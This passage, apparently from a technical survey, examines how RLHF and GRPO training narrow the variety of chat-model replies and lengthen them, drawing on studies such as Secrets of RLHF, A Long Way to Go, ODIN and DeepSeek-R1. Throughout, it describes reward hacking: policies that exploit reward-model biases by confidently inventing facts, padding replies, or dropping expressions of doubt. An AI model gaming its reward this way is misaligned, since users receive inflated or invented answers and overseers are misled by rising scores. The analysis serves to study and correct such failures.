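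The number of samples limits any metric that counts clusters. Answer entropy from $N$ samples cannot exceed $\log N$, which is 3.47 nats for the 32 samples in *The Invisible Leash* and 5.55 nats for the 256 in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. Small samples also miss rare answers and so tend to underestimate entropy. Self-BLEU rises with sample count, because each additional output is another reference that n-grams can match. A method that never appears in 32 samples may still have a probability of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. With 8,192 samples, the bound is about 0.04%.

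## Chat models whose replies become alike under a learned reward

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) is an early source for reading both diversity collapse and length growth as a warning. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a learned reward model. Zheng and colleagues applied PPO to a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a Chinese adaptation of Meta's LLaMA that they had first fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. They trained the reward model on 30,000 of the 39,000 pairs of Chinese replies that professional annotators had labelled. The PPO prompts came from 20,000 queries about helpfulness and 8,000 about harmlessness.

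In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the training loss converged and the reward kept rising, which are usually signs of successful training. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's replies with the starting model's, higher reward did not go with better replies. Three other metrics changed markedly where reward and judgement diverged: the KL divergence from the reference model, the average length of replies, and perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a policy that gives each of its own tokens a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The collapsed policy's replies were uniformly longer and had lower perplexity. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the policy had settled into fixed patterns that received abnormally high scores from the reward model.

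They found these indicators by comparing good runs with bad ones, so the curves don't show how often a healthy run would produce the same changes. Perplexity measures only how predictable each reply is from word to word, so ten predictable replies to one prompt may still differ from one another.

Of the remedies Zheng and colleagues tried, only a KL penalty or a term for policy entropy kept optimisation stable for long. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no real difference. Normalising the rewards and clipping them tightly kept training stable for a while, but the metrics continued to drift, which suggested that collapse would come later. They recommended the KL penalty because the entropy term was very sensitive to its settings and had no obvious advantage. Training with their final recipe, which combined the penalty with clipped rewards and several other measures,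 stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the trained model in 62% of comparisons and the starting model in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the figures were 44% and 30%.

They also observed that length and perplexity shifted in a similar way early in training under every method, including those that stayed stable, and suggested that this might reflect a bias in the reward model. An early shift therefore could not have shown which runs would later collapse.

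The warning is still current. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) equates too little diversity with "repetitive, reward-hacked responses".

### Measurements since 2023

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised with preference-trained models and found that the preference-trained models produced less varied outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* cites their paper as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. The models Kirk and colleagues compared are several generations old, and newer measurements are less consistent.

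GX-Chen and colleagues made one such measurement. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on real user prompts against a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions with a second reward model not used in training. RLOO is a method related to GRPO in which the baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others. MARA is their modification of the reward, tested with two kinds of KL penalty. The last column counts functionally distinct replies.

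| Policy | Training reward | Second reward model | EAD | Embedding diversity | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Under GRPO, embedding diversity fell by 12% while EAD, the length-corrected n-gram measure, rose by 20%. The replies became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. The count of distinct replies changed little relative to its standard error of about 0.25. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model in *I've Seen How This Goes*, EAD and embedding diversity both fell, so preference training does not always change these measures in the same way. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises developers to suspect collapse when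 entropy, the share of unique n-grams and the spread of rewards all fall together. Because EAD rose under GRPO, that rule would probably have missed the loss of variety in meaning.

This run does not look over-optimised either. The second reward model's average score rose slightly after GRPO and RLOO. However, the rise was little more than the score's standard error of 0.1, and two learned reward models may share the same faults.

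A chat model whose samples are alike can still produce much of the missing variety, but it gives that variety very little probability when asked for a single reply. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a range of commercial and open chat models for poems, stories and jokes, and scored variety by embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100. Repeated requests for one joke about a topic scored 30.0. Asking for five jokes at once scored 58.8, and asking for five jokes with their probabilities, the method of the title, scored 62.5. For poems the three scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. Stating probabilities may add little to asking for a list, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse.

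*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the similarity of a model's outputs with that of a target set of texts, and finds that outputs can be too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target in either case, so some falls in variety are corrections. The paper nevertheless accepts that preference optimisation shrinks diversity, and it cites two 2024 studies of people writing with such models. Doshi and Hauser found that help from generative AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, a loss of variety that is hard to describe as a failure of the individual replies. Padmakumar and He found that co-writing with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, made essays less varied in content.

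There are at least three ways in which a learned reward can lead to this narrowing, and one run may involve all of them.

### A pattern that the reward model overrates

Zheng and colleagues' explanation was that the policy had learned to cheat the reward model. They looked at the test pairs on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed most. For an English prompt asking for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, the reward model scored a confident but inaccurate description above a reply that asked for more details. In the Chinese pairs, it tended to score the longer reply higher, even when that reply contained made-up facts.

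An error like this can produce sameness because a policy can confidently invent an answer to nearly every question, and so earn the extra reward on prompt after prompt. Zheng and colleagues also report that the over-optimised policy's replies had moved outside the kind of text that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute falling gold scores to the same drift.

If over-optimisation causes the loss of diversity, independent judges should find that individual replies do not improve, or get worse, as the reward rises. They did find this in the 2023 run. The success of the KL penalty is weak evidence about the cause, because keeping the policy near its starting point would slow a collapse in diversity whatever its cause.

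### Raters who prefer typical text

Zhang and colleagues put the cause earlier, in the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may choose the more conventional of two equally good replies. A reward model that predicts their choices accurately will then penalise variety. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

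leaving out noise, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and the reference model's log-probability stands for typicality. Substituting this reward into the optimum of the penalised objective gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among replies of equal true quality, the optimal policy is the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one, then rescaled. This resembles sampling at a lower temperature. If many replies are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the policy favours the most typical ones.

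Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from 6,874 pairs of replies in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers tested whether the reply with the higher average log-probability per token, under a large base model, also received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving the difference in log-probability from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raised a reply's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

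That effect is substantial, but replies matched on correctness can still differ in other qualities. A clearer or more complete reply may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case $\alpha$ includes some real quality. The paper's second test is weaker. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This comparison doesn't control for quality, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

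The estimate must also be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 200 tokens, 0.57 per unit of the average corresponds to about 0.003 per unit of the total. With $\beta=0.05$, the coefficient that Zheng and colleagues used, the exponent is then about 1.06, and reference odds of 2 to 1 between two equally good replies become 2.1 to 1. Without this rescaling, the exponent would be 12.4 and the odds over 5,000 to 1. With $\beta=0.001$ and the rescaled estimate, the exponent is 3.85 and the odds are 14 to 1. These figures assume that the reward model has the same scale as the regression. They suggest that typicality bias alone sharpens the distribution of replies mildly under a strong penalty and severely under a weak one.

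### An objective that favours few modes

Even an accurate reward without any taste for the typical can lead to sameness, because training that works as intended moves the policy towards $\pi^*$, however narrow that distribution is. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* asks when $\pi^*$ would spread its probability over several good replies. Two replies have equal probability under $\pi^*$ only if

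$$r(y_2)-r(y_1)=\beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\right].$$

A rarer reply is as likely as a common one only when its higher reward exactly offsets its rarity. In one of the paper's simulations, a common reply has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one has 1.0 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. The common reply is more likely above that value and the rarer one below it. At $\beta=0.01$, the rarer reply is about ten billion times as likely as the common one.

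For chat models, the important case is two replies with nearly equal rewards, because a learned reward model outputs real numbers and exact ties almost never occur. Training raised the mean reward by about four points in the runs tabulated above. A gap of 0.1 on that scale could easily be noise, but at $\beta=0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, it multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply relative to the other by $e^{100}$.

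When replies have exactly equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their relative odds from the reference model, so it is narrow only if that model already strongly favoured one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as collapse, because they call a distribution multimodal only when every high-reward reply has a high probability. But training in this case only fails to broaden the starting model's variety among good replies, without reducing it.

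*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The probability does stay above zero, but in practice a reply with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in a sample. The disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse", and the variety of sampled replies is what matters to anyone who reads them.

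Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence instead. Training minimises the "reverse" KL, which is averaged over the policy's own samples, so it can stay low even when the policy leaves out whole regions of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that a sufficiently flexible policy can match the target under either direction, so the shape of the target matters more. Both may be right about different policies, since only a policy that cannot represent $\pi^*$, like Dymetman's toy model, has to leave something out.

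The update rule can narrow the policy further. GX-Chen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model the same reward for answering 1 or 2, and all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred. The optimum preserves the starting odds, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, works through a small case without a penalty. A policy chooses between "wedding", with a reward of 1, and "party", with a reward of 0.5, and its baseline is the most recent reward. Choosing party after wedding gives an advantage of −0.5, and choosing wedding after party gives +0.5. Both updates favour wedding, whose probability climbs from 50% to 88% in four episodes and tends to 100%, even though party earns half as much reward.

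*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the objective of maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty can only oppose. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. At the optimum, each outcome's probability is then proportional to its reward, so wedding would have a probability of two thirds and party one third.

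This theory assumes that the training code applies the penalty in the formula, but often it doesn't. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined the common implementations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. GRPO usually puts an estimate of the divergence directly into the loss. The estimate is correct on average but its gradient is not, so training does not optimise the intended objective. If a program puts the plain log-ratio of the two models' probabilities into the loss, the gradient averages zero and there is effectively no penalty. Putting the same log-ratio in the reward instead gives the right gradient. Shah and colleagues tested this on reasoning tasks, but the algebra doesn't depend on the task, so a chat run with a nominal penalty may be moving towards a policy other than $\pi^*$.

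### When sameness counts as gaming

A pattern that the reward model overrates counts as gaming if the policy produces it instead of doing the task, as when it replies with an invented recipe. Opening every reply with the same compliment is not gaming if the policy then answers the question properly, even though the reward model has overrated the compliment.

Typicality bias usually differs from gaming because a familiar joke still meets the request, and the raters did prefer it. But they compared only two replies at a time and never judged a larger set of jokes. The reward model also scores each reply alone, so the training signal contains nothing about whether users have already read the same joke many times. If the designers value variety, the true score can fall while the proxy reward rises, which is over-optimisation without gaming. It becomes gaming when the prompt asks for something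 unusual and the policy is rewarded for a conventional reply.

If a policy's replies become alike because of the objective itself, the policy is not gaming the reward. The same narrowing would happen under a perfect reward, and each reply could be excellent.

A diversity statistic cannot distinguish these cases, since all of them lower it. Independent ratings of single replies help to identify an overrated pattern. Separating the other two causes takes an intervention, and MARA provides one for the objective. For every reply $y$ above a reward threshold, it replaces the reward with

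$$r(z)+\beta\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right],$$

where $z$ is the good reply that the reference model finds most probable. In the version with the reverse KL, substituting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ makes every good reply equally likely. The reward model stays the same, so any variety that returns must have been missing because of the objective or the updates. In the table above, the count of distinct replies is 4.62 for MARA with a forward KL penalty and 3.88 for RLOO, a difference of about two standard errors. Embedding diversity did not recover in either version. On this small model, then, the objective seems to account for part of the narrowing at most. A matching test for typicality bias would subtract the estimated likelihood term from the reward and leave the rest of the training alone. *Verbalized Sampling* changes the prompt instead, so its gains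 in variety don't show how much of the loss came from the raters.

A model can also game a diversity reward by varying its replies in unhelpful ways. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a chat model with a reward for the distance between replies, and had to guard against replies that were irrelevant, padded or in the wrong language. It gave the diversity reward only to replies that a reward model scored above a threshold, set for each prompt from the starting model's own replies. Given a different numbered role in each prompt, the trained model named 40 distinct shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with 18 for the starting model. The trained model's average score on seven general benchmarks also rose.

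## Chat models whose replies grow longer under a learned reward

In Zheng and colleagues' collapsed run, replies grew longer as well as more alike. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. A reward model's bias towards longer replies usually comes from the comparisons used to train it.

### From preference data to longer replies

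People who compare two answers tend to choose the longer one, though not by a wide margin. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this tendency in three datasets used to train helpful models. In WebGPT, which contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, the longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs. In Stack, which takes its preferences from upvotes on technical questions, the figure was 59.6%. It was highest, at 63.1%, in RLCD, a set of dialogues in which a language model wrote both replies, with prompts designed to make one better than the other. No person chose between the replies in RLCD, so biased raters are not the only source of the preference for longer answers.

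Pairwise training turns this skew into a reward for length. Suppose a reward model could observe only length and gave $w$ points per token. If the preferred answer in a pair is $\Delta$ tokens longer, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\Delta}},$$

and its slope at $w=0$ is $-\Delta/2$. Training therefore raises $w$ from zero whenever preferred answers are longer on average. If all pairs differ by 50 tokens and the longer answer wins a share $q$ of them, the loss is smallest at

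$$w=\frac{1}{50}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

WebGPT's 55.7% corresponds to about 0.0046 points per token. A real reward model also has access to the content, but length remains an easy predictor where good content is hard to recognise.

Optimisation can turn even this small slope into a large increase in length. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the starting lengths are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to length, the mean length rises by $ws^2/\beta$. With $s=30$ tokens and $\beta=0.04$, the coefficient that Singhal and colleagues used, the increase is about 103 tokens. A preference for longer replies that is only slightly above chance could thus double a mean length of 100 tokens. The calculation assumes that reward keeps rising linearly beyond the lengths seen in the comparisons,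 which is the kind of extrapolation Gao and colleagues warned about.

Reward models can depend on length more than the human raters did. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People had preferred the longer reply in 66% of the test pairs. The reward model scored the longer reply higher in 86.8% of those pairs, but it scored the shorter reply higher in only 39.3% of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it scored the longer reply higher in about 78% of all pairs.

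Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason in how the reward models trained. For each training pair, they tracked the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. It stayed near zero for most pairs, which suggests that the models learned little from them. When the difference was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it ranked the pair correctly and when it did not. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have an outsized influence on the models.

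This may be why balancing the data had mixed results. The researchers removed pairs of answers until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. In RLCD, the correlation between length and reward among replies to the same prompt fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. In WebGPT it fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing worked well only in Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter replies than the starting model and won 57% of comparisons against the ordinary PPO policy.

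PPO does not lengthen replies under every learned reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness judgements, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make replies longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless. The outputs still began to look strange eventually, so the lack of length growth did not mean that training was going well.

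### How much of the reward gain came from length

*A Long Way to Go* splits the reward gain on the helpfulness datasets into the part that comes from longer replies and the part that doesn't. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO, grouped replies from before and after training into 20-token length bins, and measured the change in reward within each bin. They then averaged these changes, weighting each bin by its number of replies, to estimate how much reward would have risen if length had stayed the same.

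| Dataset | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Reward gain | Gain at fixed length | Share at fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

In WebGPT and Stack, few bins contained replies from both before and after training, which made those estimates unreliable, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong. With the stronger penalty, mean length after training was only 120 tokens in WebGPT but hardly changed in Stack (250) and RLCD (97). The shares at fixed length were 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's replies started close to the maximum length, which left less room for gains from length.

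### A reward that only counts tokens

The split concerns the proxy reward, and longer replies might also have been better ones. To test how far length alone would go, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest at a target length $L$ of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also tried a method without training, which drew eight replies from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each result with the starting model's ordinary replies on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with mean length in tokens in brackets.

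| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the learned and length-only rewards are practically indistinguishable. The length-only reward, which ignores content, reproduced most of the improvement that people usually credited to human preferences.

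The result also casts doubt on model judges, whose win rates were the standard evidence that training had improved a chat model. The judges gave similar win rates to a policy trained on preferences and one trained on a token count. Either the learned reward changed little about the policy besides length, or the win rates did not reflect the other changes. If the judges score long replies higher, as the reward model does, both the reward and the win rate can rise without any improvement in quality.

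A preference for length does not explain all the results, however. In WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight replies were longer than those of the length-only policy, yet won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this gap. Repetitive padding is improbable under the reference model, so the policy had to lengthen its replies in plausible ways, such as adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% in WebGPT and 51% in RLCD. In Stack, the longest reply won about as often as replies from any trained policy, so the win rate is least informative there.

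### Newer models trained with and without length control

A newer experiment asked whether a policy could obtain the same gains without the extra length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 chat models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on prompts from real users. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a learned reward model. They compared ordinary GRPO with Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), which changes the reward of each rollout $i$ to

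$$\hat R_i = \frac{R_i}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell_i$ is its length, $\bar\ell$ the mean length of the rollouts for that prompt, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction.

A more common remedy subtracts a penalty for each token, so shortening even a useless reply can raise its reward. Under GR3, the gain from shortening a reply is proportional to its original reward. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value Li and colleagues used for mathematics, halving a reply of the group's mean length raises its rescaled reward from 0.60 to 0.69 if its original reward is 0.8. If the original reward is 0.1, the rescaled reward rises only from 0.075 to 0.086.

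For chat, Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00133, so a reply twice as long as average loses only about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average one. Such a small correction can still matter because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. They passed the reward model's scores through a sigmoid function, which flattens as it approaches 1, so the spread probably shrank as replies improved, which would have given the length term more influence. This would fit the run, in which length first grew and then fell once reward had levelled off, whereas under ordinary GRPO it kept growing.

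The researchers used a model to judge the chat models' replies to two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval. They reported a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval but applied no length control to Arena-Hard-Auto.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
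| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's replies and raised its score by 13.4 points. GR3 raised the score by 15.6 points while adding only seven tokens. Any judge bias towards long replies should have helped the GRPO model, so its extra thousand or so tokens seem to have added nothing to its score. The loss function alone can also lengthen replies, but both methods use the same one, so it does not explain the difference in length.

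Li and colleagues call the GRPO result severe reward hacking, which seems too strong for the larger model. That model improved on both benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, which controls for length, so the extra length was wasteful but there is no sign of over-optimisation. The smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%, while its Arena-Hard-Auto score, which was not corrected for length, rose by 19 points. This looks much more like over-optimisation, although a correction for such a large difference in length depends heavily on the fitted formula. Both models' replies roughly doubled in length on Arena-Hard-Auto, so the amount of growth did not show which model had deteriorated.

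### Removing length from the reward model

GR3 leaves the reward model unchanged and counteracts its preference during training. Other methods try to remove the preference from the reward model itself.

*ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal representation. One is meant to score quality and the other length. The pairwise loss uses their sum, so the length head can account for raters' tendency to choose longer replies. A further term,

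$$|\rho(r_Q,\ell)|-\rho(r_L,\ell),$$

penalises any correlation $\rho$ between the quality score $r_Q$ and length, and rewards a high correlation between the length score $r_L$ and length. Training the policy then uses only the quality head.

Kendall's $\tau$ rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting the raters' choices barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head still scored the longer reply higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model, calculated the same way. A correlation pooled across many prompts can therefore disappear while longer replies still tend to score higher than shorter replies to the same prompt.

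Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that linear corrections do not match how length affects reward. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and then a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. Training then alternates between refitting the small network to the relation between length and reward, and training the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore lower the scores of long replies by more than their length had raised them.

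Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models, all based on Qwen2.5-7B. They used each to pick the best of eight replies and to label 8,000 pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the resulting replies with the starting model's. Raters had preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs. The second column shows roughly how often each reward model scored the longer reply higher, calculated from the model's reported accuracies.

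| Reward model | Longer reply scored higher | Length-controlled win rate, best of eight | Mean tokens | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 68.3% | 148 | 58.6% | 254 |
| Linear length penalty | 63% | 69.2% | 144 | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 63% | 71.4% | 115 | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 57% | 72.6% | 125 | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM chose the longer reply about as often as the raters did and had the highest win rates. However, these tests did not include reinforcement learning, where a policy is updated over many steps and can come to exploit any remaining weaknesses in the corrected reward.

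In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) seek a reward that would not change if the same reply were longer but otherwise equivalent. Such pairs of replies are hard to construct, so the researchers instead require reward to be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that any such reward must meet under their causal model. They sort replies into bins by length and penalise differences between the bins' reward distributions. Unlike a penalty on correlation, this can detect a curved relation between length and reward. However, if longer replies are truly better on average, full independence also removes part of the real signal. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected replies, so reward can still be related to length where preferred replies tend to be longer.

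Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can also leave it biased towards short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words, or 477 in a deliberately verbose version. An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was verbose. Several newer models, including the Skywork model in the GR3 experiment, chose it more often when it was concise, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Chat replies doubled in length under the same Skywork model, so the direction of a length bias seems to depend on the task.

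A length correction can look successful only because researchers check it with the statistic it was designed to change. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, the four newer models now favoured shorter text, and in three of them this preference was stronger than any length preference they had before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer text. The correlation within prompts matters more than the pooled one because policy training compares replies to the same prompt.

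### When extra length is wanted

Replies may grow longer partly because people often want more detail. Zhao and colleagues concede that thorough explanations tend to receive higher ratings than brief, vague ones and that users sometimes ask for long answers. The sample outputs of Singhal and colleagues show both useful and useless growth. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose a mixture of iron and aluminium nails and discussed the other options. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave a similar explanation, then added unrequested remarks on medical conditions and medication.

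Comparing policies at equal length is a first test, because any advantage that remains doesn't depend on writing more. In *ODIN*, Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted GPT-4's scores against mean length. At mean lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with the quality head outscored the best ones trained with the ordinary reward model. Eight students also compared policies of similar mean length and favoured those trained with the quality head, by a margin that widened as replies got longer. The students' instructions listed brevity among the criteria, so they weren't neutral about length either.

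If the advantage disappears at equal length, the judges may have been rewarding padding, or the extra text may have contained the detail they wanted. Two further tests can help to distinguish these explanations. The first is to lengthen the starting model's replies without adding information and check whether the judges' ratings rise. The longest-of-eight comparison is a rough version of this test, and it suggests that the judges favoured length itself to some extent in Stack but little in WebGPT. The second is to train another policy with length held down, as in GR3, and check whether its replies lose to the longer ones, which they did not for Qwen3-8B.

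Judges may still miss the loss of something useful, so a test should also measure correctness. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty proportional to length. At the strongest setting, mean length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty had left both factual accuracy and confidence at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers' explanation is that expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to score them lower, so a policy penalised for length drops them.

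## Reasoning models whose answers lengthen during mathematics training

Answers lengthen in many mathematics runs that use an exact checker, even though the checker tests only the final answer and extra words do not raise the reward by themselves. A learned reward model, by contrast, can directly give longer replies a higher score.

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO and rule-based rewards. A simple prompt template required the model to give its reasoning before its final answer. The model's "thinking time", the length of its reasoning, rose steadily throughout training, as did its accuracy. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6%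 to 71.0%, or to 86.7% with majority voting over several answers.

DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the model had learned to think for longer. They described the growth in answer length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation" and credited it with fostering more sophisticated behaviour. Their main example was an "aha moment" partway through training, when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often while re-examining its work.

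Accuracy on a separate benchmark more than quadrupled, so this run is unlikely to have been over-optimised. But an accurate model can still write more than it needs to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, questioned the "aha moment" and traced part of the growth in length to the training loss. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which already produced phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

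### How GRPO's loss treats long answers

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout, then averages over the rollouts. Leaving out clipping, which limits the size of an update, its gradient for one prompt $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts and $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $o_i$ in tokens. The inner sum is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole rollout. To follow the gradient of expected reward, training would multiply this sum by the advantage $A_i$. GRPO multiplies it by $A_i/|o_i|$ instead, so the weight on each token shrinks as the rollout gets longer.

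Suppose that two of four rollouts are correct. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Dividing the advantage by the answer's length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.001 in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the shorter wrong answer ten times as strongly, which shifts probability towards long wrong answers. For correct answers of the same lengths, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001, so training favours short correct answers.

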